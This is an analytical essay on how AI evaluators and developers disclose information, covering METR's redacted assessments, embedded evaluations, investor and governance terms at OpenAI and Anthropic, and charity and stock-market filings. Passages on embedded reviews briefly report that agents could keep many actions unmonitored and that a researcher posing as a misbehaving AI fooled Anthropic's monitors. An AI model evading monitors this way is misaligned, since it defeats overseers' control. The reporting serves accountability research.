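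This defence seems reasonable for a pilot but weaker for a routine exercise. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. If one of the four participants were missing from the next report, people would notice but would not know why. METR could announce the participants at the start, which would make any withdrawal public but might deter some companies from joining. A milder step would be to publish only how many companies started, although with so few leading developers, outsiders might guess which had left.

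### METR's need for good relations

METR says its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the design of the pilot, including lenient terms such as the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions, such as how readily METR contested deletions. In some cases METR dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

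Careful writers often drop weak claims, so the practice alone is not very worrying. It would be a problem if METR were stricter with weak claims that embarrassed a company than with those that flattered it, and METR does not address this. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is probably true as long as evaluation is voluntary.

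METR needs good relations with Anthropic, but its conclusions are not necessarily soft. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low catastrophic risk from its models automating research. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR did agree with the claim itself, based on other evidence. An evaluator afraid of offending Anthropic would probably not have published these criticisms. However, METR could demonstrate these faults because they were in a written document. The need for good relations may have more effect on judgements that outsiders cannot check, such as whether to contest a deletion.

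How much readers learn about these pressures depends on which document they read. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risk. It links to the full report but mentions neither the silent exit nor the deletions. METR covers free tokens and staff conflicts on its general pages but not in the executive summary of the Frontier Risk Report, where one extra sentence would have been enough for the tokens.

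### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR's other engagements had quite different publication terms:

| Work | Limits on publication | What METR could tell readers, or did tell them, about deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and early Claude | No right to publish | Nothing |
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Some passages removed | The kinds of text removed, and that the conclusions were unaffected |
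| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Companies could remove non-public facts about themselves | Only deletions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing independently |
| Study of Anthropic's pace of progress, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything | Its level of access, that deletions existed, and whether findings depended on them |

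Lucas Sato of METR listed the deletions from the GPT-5 report in an online comment. The deleted material included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning.

The OpenAI review shows that evaluators can have deep access but face tight limits on publication. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. For three weeks, escorted on site and using devices that stayed in the building, they could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since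 fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. It then submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so readers got a shortened one.

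METR could still warn readers that some of its key findings were missing. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

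Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is plausible, since a precise account of what speeds up AI research might well help rivals. But the safety and commercial reasons apply to the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell which one led to a given redaction.

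Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR still published its finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted study. A second reader with full access could at least check whether the redactions were justified.

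METR has sometimes reviewed a developer's redactions. In 2025 it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's redaction decisions (METR, 2025). The February 2026 report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But the report relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had summarised or left out, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A developer that omits sensitive material from a report may therefore leave outsiders with no redactions to review.

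### Evaluators inside the company

The OpenAI review was an embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires this, with access equivalent to an employee's. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm".

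Apollo's "Principles for Embedded Evaluations", published on 30 September, centre on assessing particular claims and publicly reporting the results. This could make redaction less damaging. If a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a certain kind of sabotage, an evaluator can publish a verdict on that claim while keeping the technical details secret. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would know exactly which claim it had judged.

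Every new project at Apollo starts at the highest level of confidentiality, and staff have to justify any reduction. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from its publications. It can follow these rules and still publish its verdicts, but its contract with the developer will probably determine how much the public sees.

METR's confidentiality practice is similar. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the unreleased model's output, and they use a secret copy of the analysis code. METR trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Developers worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, so these precautions presumably help evaluators gain access. But restricting who sees the output also means that fewer colleagues can check the work. The published parts of METR's policy deal more with what staff may say about developers,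 while Apollo's deal more with what Apollo publishes.

Embedding an evaluator can also make a cooperative company look worse. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on a project in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had covered the researcher's notes. METR discloses that an Anthropic employee initiated this work separately from the risk assessment. Without that information, readers might see the extra detail about Anthropic and wrongly conclude that its monitoring was the weakest.

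### Shared standards

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the closest thing to a common rule on independence, and it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. METR has little to disclose about fees, but its free tokens and its need for access are both potential conflicts. Its footnote about working relationships is a good example of how to disclose the need for access. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page. People in young professions often help write the rules for their own field, but this makes the standard a weaker check than one written by outsiders.

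Other guidance mostly concerns the test itself. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles for all kinds of evaluators, including developers and governments. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the paper as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details such as datasets on biological weapons or ways round a model's safeguards. The exceptions are meant to prevent misuse and keep test material from contaminating later results. The summary doesn't give commercial secrecy as a reason, so Anthropic's worry about helping others go faster fits these exceptions better than its commercial concern does.

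OpenAI, like Apollo, recommends that reports specify which claim a test was designed to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies considerable discretion over when to do them.

None of this guidance can make a company stay in an assessment. After the Frontier Risk Report, the campaign group Secure AI Now called on Congress, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, to make third-party evaluation mandatory. A legal duty could stop companies from leaving without saying so, and could also settle who may redact what. But companies might then give less of the voluntary help that METR has received. Two of Anthropic's leading experts on measuring AI's effect on research met METR's team often and spent substantial time collecting data for the November study. It would be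 harder to require that kind of effort by law than to require the company to hand over the data.

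## Company announcements about structure, investors and licences

An evaluator's report describes how a developer's models behave, but rarely covers who owns the developer or who could overrule its managers. For that information, outsiders mostly depend on what the company announces when it reorganises or raises money. US law requires private companies to publish very little about their owners, so the company largely decides which terms to reveal.

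To judge an investor's influence, a reader would need to know its percentage of the shares, its votes, any convertible notes it holds, and any other rights it bought, such as a licence to the technology. Few announcements cover all of these.

### OpenAI's new structure

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. In the main announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion but gave no percentage and did not mention Microsoft. OpenAI's *Our structure* reported that the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The figures are consistent, since the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes both imply a total value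 of about $500 billion. OpenAI did not name the other investors.

OpenAI was clearer about control. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. But seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board after the restructuring. The eighth, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, attends as an observer without a vote. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would also serve only on the Foundation's board. It says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", which may well be true in ordinary times. But if the Foundation ever wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to oppose a board they also sit on.

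The Foundation also gains when the company grows. If a safety decision cut OpenAI Group's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion on paper, slightly more than the $25 billion it has committed to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. This link is a conflict of interest that recusal cannot remove, though OpenAI presents it as an advantage because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds.

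The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. It receives them if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would value the company at $5 trillion or more. OpenAI did not publish the number of shares, saying only that the extra equity would be "significant", but it claimed that the Foundation was positioned to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. Microsoft's stake was slightly bigger at the time, so readers could not check this claim without knowing the size of the warrant.

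Later figures support the claim. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the percentages had not changed, Microsoft's stake would have been worth about $146 billion. The $167 billion total came from a tax filing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), so outsiders got it more than a year after the announcement.

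OpenAI said less about what investors had gained. Its old structure capped their earnings, with any value above the cap going to the nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that the size of this cap was not transparent. Neither Taylor's post nor *Our structure* mentions the cap's removal. Readers have to infer it from the statement that all holders now own "traditional stock", which gains value in proportion to the company. The warrant may be a partial replacement, since it also gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI does extraordinarily well.

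Taylor also wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, without listing them.

### Microsoft's licence and share of revenue

On the same day, OpenAI (2025) described Microsoft's rights in much more detail than developers usually give. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but not OpenAI's consumer hardware. They also covered models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that OpenAI did not define. OpenAI also did not say whether Microsoft would have to stop using a model that OpenAI withdrew for safety reasons. If Microsoft could keep using it, the Foundation would not control every copy of OpenAI's technology.

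OpenAI calculated Microsoft's 27% stake on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts securities that could become shares as if they already had. This is a reasonable way to measure ownership, but it does not show how many votes Microsoft has.

OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. An early verdict would therefore have saved OpenAI money, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. A panel was a sensible way to handle this conflict, but OpenAI did not explain who would choose the experts or how they would define AGI.

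Six months later the two companies changed the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 whatever its technology could do, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The change removed the financial reason these payments had given OpenAI to declare AGI early. The announcement did not cover the panel or the research methods, so readers could not tell whether those October terms still applied.

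OpenAI disclosed neither the percentage of revenue it pays Microsoft nor the cap on those payments. Quartz (2026) reported that a source had told the broadcaster CNBC the rate was 20%. The cap is $38 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, which relays a report by the news site The Information. That figure comes from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. If both numbers are right, the payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in revenue that counts towards the cap. According to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*, OpenAI will save an estimated $97 billion through 2030.

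These numbers affect what Microsoft wants from OpenAI. Until payments reach the cap, Microsoft earns something from every extra sale, even if OpenAI loses money on it. Afterwards, Microsoft gains only through its shares, so it should care more about OpenAI's long-term value. Outsiders who knew only that a cap existed could not tell when this would happen.

OpenAI was more candid with prospective investors than with the public. In a document it gave them, it described Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. CNBC saw the document, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. OpenAI called this standard legal language that it had used for years, which is probably right, but the public announcements in October and April contained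 no such warning.

### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's announcements reveal less about ownership. In 2023, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a "minority stake", which could mean anything below half. It also stated that Anthropic's governance would not change. In 2024 Anthropic announced another $4 billion from Amazon and again called Amazon a minority investor. The companies did not disclose the percentage, and Amazon got no seat on Anthropic's board or trust, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

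In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. The following April, Anthropic announced an investment of $5 billion from Amazon and up to $20 billion more "in the future", without giving the share price or the conditions for the later money.

Journalists reported some details that the company announcements left out. The later $20 billion of Amazon's investment in Anthropic depends on "certain commercial milestones", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Ties With Up to $25 Billion Investment*. Google's investment is also partly conditional. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic, that Google would pay $10 billion at once and another $30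 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets.

Up to $50 billion from the two companies therefore depended on unpublished targets, which are probably the most important omission in Anthropic's announcements. If the targets concern sales, delaying a model for safety reasons could cost Anthropic investment as well as revenue. The stock-market listing has since made that money less important by raising about twice as much, but Anthropic could not be sure how a listing would go when it agreed to the terms.

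Amazon's total investment in Anthropic was about $18 billion by October 2026. That was $5 billion more than its earlier $8 billion and April's first payment combined, so Anthropic seems to have received some of the later money. The announcements do not show whether it had to meet a milestone to get it.

The share price also matters. *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the April deal valued the company at $350 billion before the new money. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Amazon had got better terms than other recent investors. That is only partly fair, because investors in February had paid the same price, although by April others were offering to invest at a valuation of more than $800 billion.

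In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round that valued it at $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. At that price, the shares Amazon bought for $5 billion in April would have cost about $12.9 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price partly to secure computing power from Amazon. If so, the discount was in effect a payment to a supplier, and readers of Anthropic's April post alone could not have known about it.

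The May announcement names more than 30 investors but not the size of any of their stakes. It attributes $15 billion to cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. The other $10 billion is probably Google's, because it matches the company's first payment. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic before its April deal, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest, which drew on CNBC. Google bought its first 10% or so in 2023 for $300 million.

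The table compares what the companies put in their own announcements. A dash means that the announcement leaves the point out.

| Announcement | Sum | Percentage | Votes or board seats | Valuation | Conditions or conversion terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its Foundation, October 2025 | About $130 billion in shares | 26% | Appoints and removes all directors | About $500 billion, by implication | Warrant, without the number of shares |
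| OpenAI on Microsoft, October 2025 | About $135 billion in shares | Roughly 27% | – | About $500 billion, by implication | "As-converted", without the terms |
| Anthropic on Amazon, 2023 | Up to $4 billion | "Minority" | Governance "unchanged" | – | – |
| Anthropic on Amazon, 2024 | $4 billion | "Minority" | – | – | – |
| Anthropic on Microsoft and Nvidia, November 2025 | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion | – | – | – | – |
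| Anthropic on Amazon, April 2026 | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's funding round, May 2026 | $65 billion | – | – | $965 billion | – |

None of the Anthropic posts mentions Amazon's convertible notes or any licence like Microsoft's. Perhaps no investor has such a licence, or perhaps Anthropic chose not to announce one.

### The design of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

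Anthropic's main answer to concerns about investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it introduced in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets its five trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, later explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of the five directors, then two and eventually three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

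The trustees also get advance notice of certain major actions and can ask Anthropic for information. Neither account mentions a power to veto a model release. To stop one, the trustees would presumably have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors might not act in time.

The trust is only partly independent of Anthropic. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. But Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new appointments. The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know about it, and Anthropic can refuse some of their requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid unreasonable expense.

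There are three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They can also agree on one with the board, but only until they can elect most of the directors. This time limit makes sense because after that point the trustees could probably control both consents. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the figure.

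The lawyers call this last route a "failsafe". The argument for it is that such a trust was untried, and trustees who answer only to each other might use their power badly. The argument against it is that stockholders would have the strongest reason to override the trust when it matters most, which is when safety would cost them a lot of money. The strength of either argument depends largely on how big the majority must be and who has the votes.

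### How outsiders read the founding documents

In May 2024, long before Anthropic published a stock-market filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an online forum, argued that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and so had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The post did not claim to know that the trust was powerless.

Forum members then examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (the founding document a company files with the state), its bylaws and a voting agreement among its shareholders. The certificate is legally binding, so it is better evidence than a blog post. One member tentatively concluded that the stockholder majority the certificate required was reasonable. The same member had worried about a rule that lets the company and some groups of stockholders enforce the trust agreement in court. Someone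 with no ties to Anthropic said this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but the member had not verified this.

However, the documents did not show who held the voting shares. One funding round included both voting and non-voting shares, and outsiders could not tell which investors held which. A news article later added to the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reported that Amazon and Google, whose shares carry no votes, would have no say in rewriting the trust's rules.

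Because Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, the two companies cannot override the trust, but other shareholders can do so more easily. Amazon and Google now own about 28% of Anthropic together. If theirs were the only non-voting shares and the rules required 80% of the voting shares to override the trust, shareholders with about 58% of the whole company could do it. Any group, including the founders, with more than a fifth of the votes could block a change, so who holds the voting shares matters as much as the threshold.

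The trust agreement remained private. Forum members wanted to know whether the trustees had a duty to ensure that Anthropic earned a profit, and whether the voting agreement let anyone decide how the trust's shares were voted. One asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any major concerns.

The members also noticed that two of the original trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left and that nobody had replaced them by the end of May 2024. According to the post, these were the two trustees with the most expertise in AI safety. Matheny had left months earlier because of a potential conflict of interest, but the post's author had not heard about it. Anthropic does announce new trustees. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, it also explained again how the trust chooses its members. Outsiders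 would find it easier to follow the trust's work if the company announced departures as promptly as appointments.

Public documents reveal changes in a company's structure only if somebody reads them. Elon Musk's company xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, a status similar to a PBC's. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI changed its charter in May 2024 to end that status and did not announce the change. A year later it was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation, and the change became widely known only in August 2025.

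### Apollo Research becomes a company

In January 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply, and it wanted to build products that monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents. It named all ten investors in its first funding round, which was led by the venture firm 50Y, but did not disclose how much they invested or what share of the company they received.

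Apollo also reserved two board seats, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him. On a board of six, two mission directors would still have only a third of the votes. They may have extra powers, such as a veto over a sale of the company, but the announcement does not mention any, or explain who can appoint or remove mission directors. Apollo's certificate of incorporation may answer these questions.

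The new company also had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property, which charitable donations had helped to create. If it paid too little, investors would benefit at the expense of the charity. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the price the firm set. This was sensible, because the same people probably had influence on both sides of the sale. But Apollo did not publish the price, the name of the firm or a list of what it bought. Research methods with no established product are hard to value, so even an honest valuer could have chosen from a wide range of prices.

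Apollo's products may create a new commercial tie. Apollo wants to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include developers whose models it evaluates. Its published norms ban grants and investments from such developers, but that ban doesn't cover product sales. Apollo says the product team will be separate from its research, which should help, but the company could still lose a customer over a harsh evaluation.

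A fund that owns part of Apollo might also own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. If its stake in the developer were larger, the fund could lose more from a damaging Apollo report on that developer than it gained from Apollo's reputation for honesty. Apollo bans investments from developers, but the ban does not appear to cover funds that own shares in them. The announcement does not discuss the investors' other holdings.

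Outsiders can check for some ties by comparing investor lists. None of Apollo's ten investors is among those that Anthropic named in its May 2026 round. This is weak evidence that the two share no investors, because Anthropic named only the significant investors in that round, and Apollo's backers could have bought shares earlier or through another fund. Anthropic's list does include Situational Awareness LP, the investment fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who is a donor to the research group Epoch AI.

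Filings will only partly show which AI developers, if any, Apollo's ten investors own shares in. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investment managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares have to include any Anthropic shares in their quarterly reports. Small venture funds and private individuals generally do not have to report, and OpenAI's shares are not listed. Apollo could ask its investors and publish their answers.

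## Tax returns and stock-market filings

Apollo Research chose how much to publish about its new investors. US law gives less choice to charities, which file a public tax return every year, and to companies that want to sell shares to the public. These organisations write their own filings, but the law specifies many of the subjects they must cover and punishes false statements. Apollo is now a private company, so neither set of rules applies to it.

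### What a US charity must report

All but the smallest US charities file the full Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, and the charity must show its latest three returns to anyone who asks. The form lists all directors and officers and their pay, the highest-paid other staff, and the five contractors the charity paid most, if they received more than $100,000.

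A charity reports deals with insiders on a separate schedule of its tax return. These include loans to directors, officers and their relatives, and business with them or with companies they control. Business generally has to be reported once payments pass $100,000 in a year, and a relative's salary once it passes $10,000. An evaluator that rented its office from a board member would probably have to report the rent, but not a board member's close friendship with someone who worked at a developer that the evaluator had a contract with.

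Another schedule lists related organisations, meaning those the charity controls, those that control it, and those under the same control. The charity must also say whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether its leaders disclose their interests every year, and how it enforces the policy. It can lawfully answer "no" to the first two questions.

A charity gives the IRS the names of its larger donors, usually those who gave $5,000 or more or, at many publicly supported charities, more than 2% of all contributions. The public copy of the return leaves out the names but normally keeps the amounts, so a reader may learn that one donor gave $8 million without learning who it was.

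Outsiders can sometimes identify a donor from the donor's own filings. A private foundation such as Good Ventures must list its grants by recipient, so a matching sum in the same year identifies the donor fairly reliably. This method fails for gifts from individuals, who file nothing public. Outsiders can trace a gift from a donor-advised fund only to the charity that runs the fund, which reports the recipient but not the person who recommended the gift.

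### What FAR.AI's returns can settle

The first of FAR.AI's three posted returns, for 2022, leaves out its income from before October of that year, when it became a separate charity. Until then, FAR.AI was a project of a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, and that income is in the sponsor's return.

Tax returns allow a partial check on FAR.AI's promise to take no more than 10% of its revenue from for-profit developers. Form 990 separates donations from "program service revenue", the fees a charity earns through its work. Consulting for developers should count as fees, so fees divided by total revenue gives a rough ceiling on the developers' share. If FAR.AI had revenue of $10 million and fees of $600,000, developers could not have paid it more than 6% of its revenue in fees. The true share might be far lower, because the category also includes fees from governments and nonprofits.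 If fees came to 14% of revenue, a reader could not tell whether FAR.AI had broken its cap.

Donations from charities acting for developers also count towards the cap, but the tax return would list them without the donor's name, so readers cannot use it to rule them out. FAR.AI has promised to publish the fraction, which would answer the question better than the tax return.

Free model use is even harder to find. The IRS tells charities to leave donated services out of revenue, so the income on METR's return probably excludes its free tokens. Returns can also be out of date. A charity whose year ends in December can file as late as the following November, and an evaluator may double in size within a year.

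### What a company must state before it sells shares

A company that files an S-1 must include audited accounts, the main risks to the business, its executives' pay and its largest shareholders. It attaches its important contracts as exhibits. It must also describe about three years of related-party transactions above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a material interest.

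The $120,000 threshold is very low for a company of Anthropic's size. For instance, Anthropic has to report Holden Karnofsky's pay if it exceeds that sum, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. But a "large shareholder" under this rule is someone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares, may not count. Their deals come under a separate rule on contracts that the business substantially depends on.

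The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, reviews an S-1 but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy. Companies are under pressure to be truthful largely because investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or an important omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

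Whether a tie is important enough to disclose in a stock-market filing depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know. A company can therefore lawfully omit a tie that matters a great deal for safety but hardly affects the share price.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, and gave no price or number of shares. Reuters saw a copy in September. Anthropic released the public version on 26 October and amended it several times before setting the share price on 18 November, so outsiders had just over three weeks with the public document before the sale. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion, excluding a separate private sale to corporate investors.

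### Sales through the cloud companies

Some of the best-known figures on Anthropic's dependence on its investors come from the leaked draft. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid back roughly $351 million of this in fees, or about 16 cents per dollar. The cloud companies were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of the year.

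The 48% in the public filing covers the first half of 2026 and includes Microsoft. The draft and the public filing agree where they overlap, as both give a share of 11% for 2023.

The fees seem to have grown much faster than the sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's payments to "channel partners", a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times. Sales through the cloud companies in the same period were about $7.8 billion. If nearly all the fees went to the cloud companies, they kept around 35 cents of each dollar, more than twice the 16 cents that Reuters calculated for 2025. Other partners must have received some of the money, so the true rate is probably lower, but only very large payments to them would bring it down to 16 cents.

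Anthropic counts the full price that a cloud customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice, because it sets the prices and provides the service. Subtracting the cloud companies' $2.7 billion cut would reduce Anthropic's half-year revenue from $16.3 billion to $13.6 billion, so OpenAI was right about the size of the difference. Whether this inflates revenue is an accounting question, and Anthropic has a reasonable case.

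### Commitments to buy computing power

The public filing gives these commitments to the main suppliers:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Its other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Through 2033 | Investor, reseller, competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Investor, lender, reseller, competitor |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | – | Investor, reseller, competitor |
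| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Competitor |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | – | Investor, lender |

The most surprising supplier is SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk, a rival of Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expected in December 2026. The monthly payment is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

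An earlier draft of the S-1 gave different amounts for some of the same suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes in his reading of the S-1, found $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. The Microsoft figure rose by almost half before the public filing. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement gave $30 billion for Microsoft, which was accurate at the time but is now a poor guide to the relationship.

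Press reports of the total vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counted at least $269 billion by adding only Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* added the named contracts to get roughly $637 billion. That matches the total for the five suppliers in the table plus the $86 billion that the Journal's report on the draft gave for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

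The largest figure, about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, comes from the amended filing of 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It is probably the best measure of what Anthropic owes in total. By comparison, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

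Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. The exhibits include an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, for the use of its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic may use the notes only for the quarterly fees on the equipment and never receives cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a $1 billion note left for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

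This arrangement lets Anthropic use chips now and pay later, which helps a fast-growing company, but its debt would keep growing during a long pause in sales. Anthropic's announcements had presented its suppliers mostly as partners and investors, and few readers would have guessed that one of them was letting it rent chips on credit.

### What Amazon and Google received for their money

Anthropic had described Amazon's stake only as a "minority" one. Based on figures in the filing, it was about 9% on a fully diluted basis, which counts options and similar rights. Amazon also held $6.2 billion of convertible notes from its 2023 and 2024 agreements, which could become another 1.84 billion shares, or about 11% of the company. At the listing price, those shares would be worth about $153 billion.

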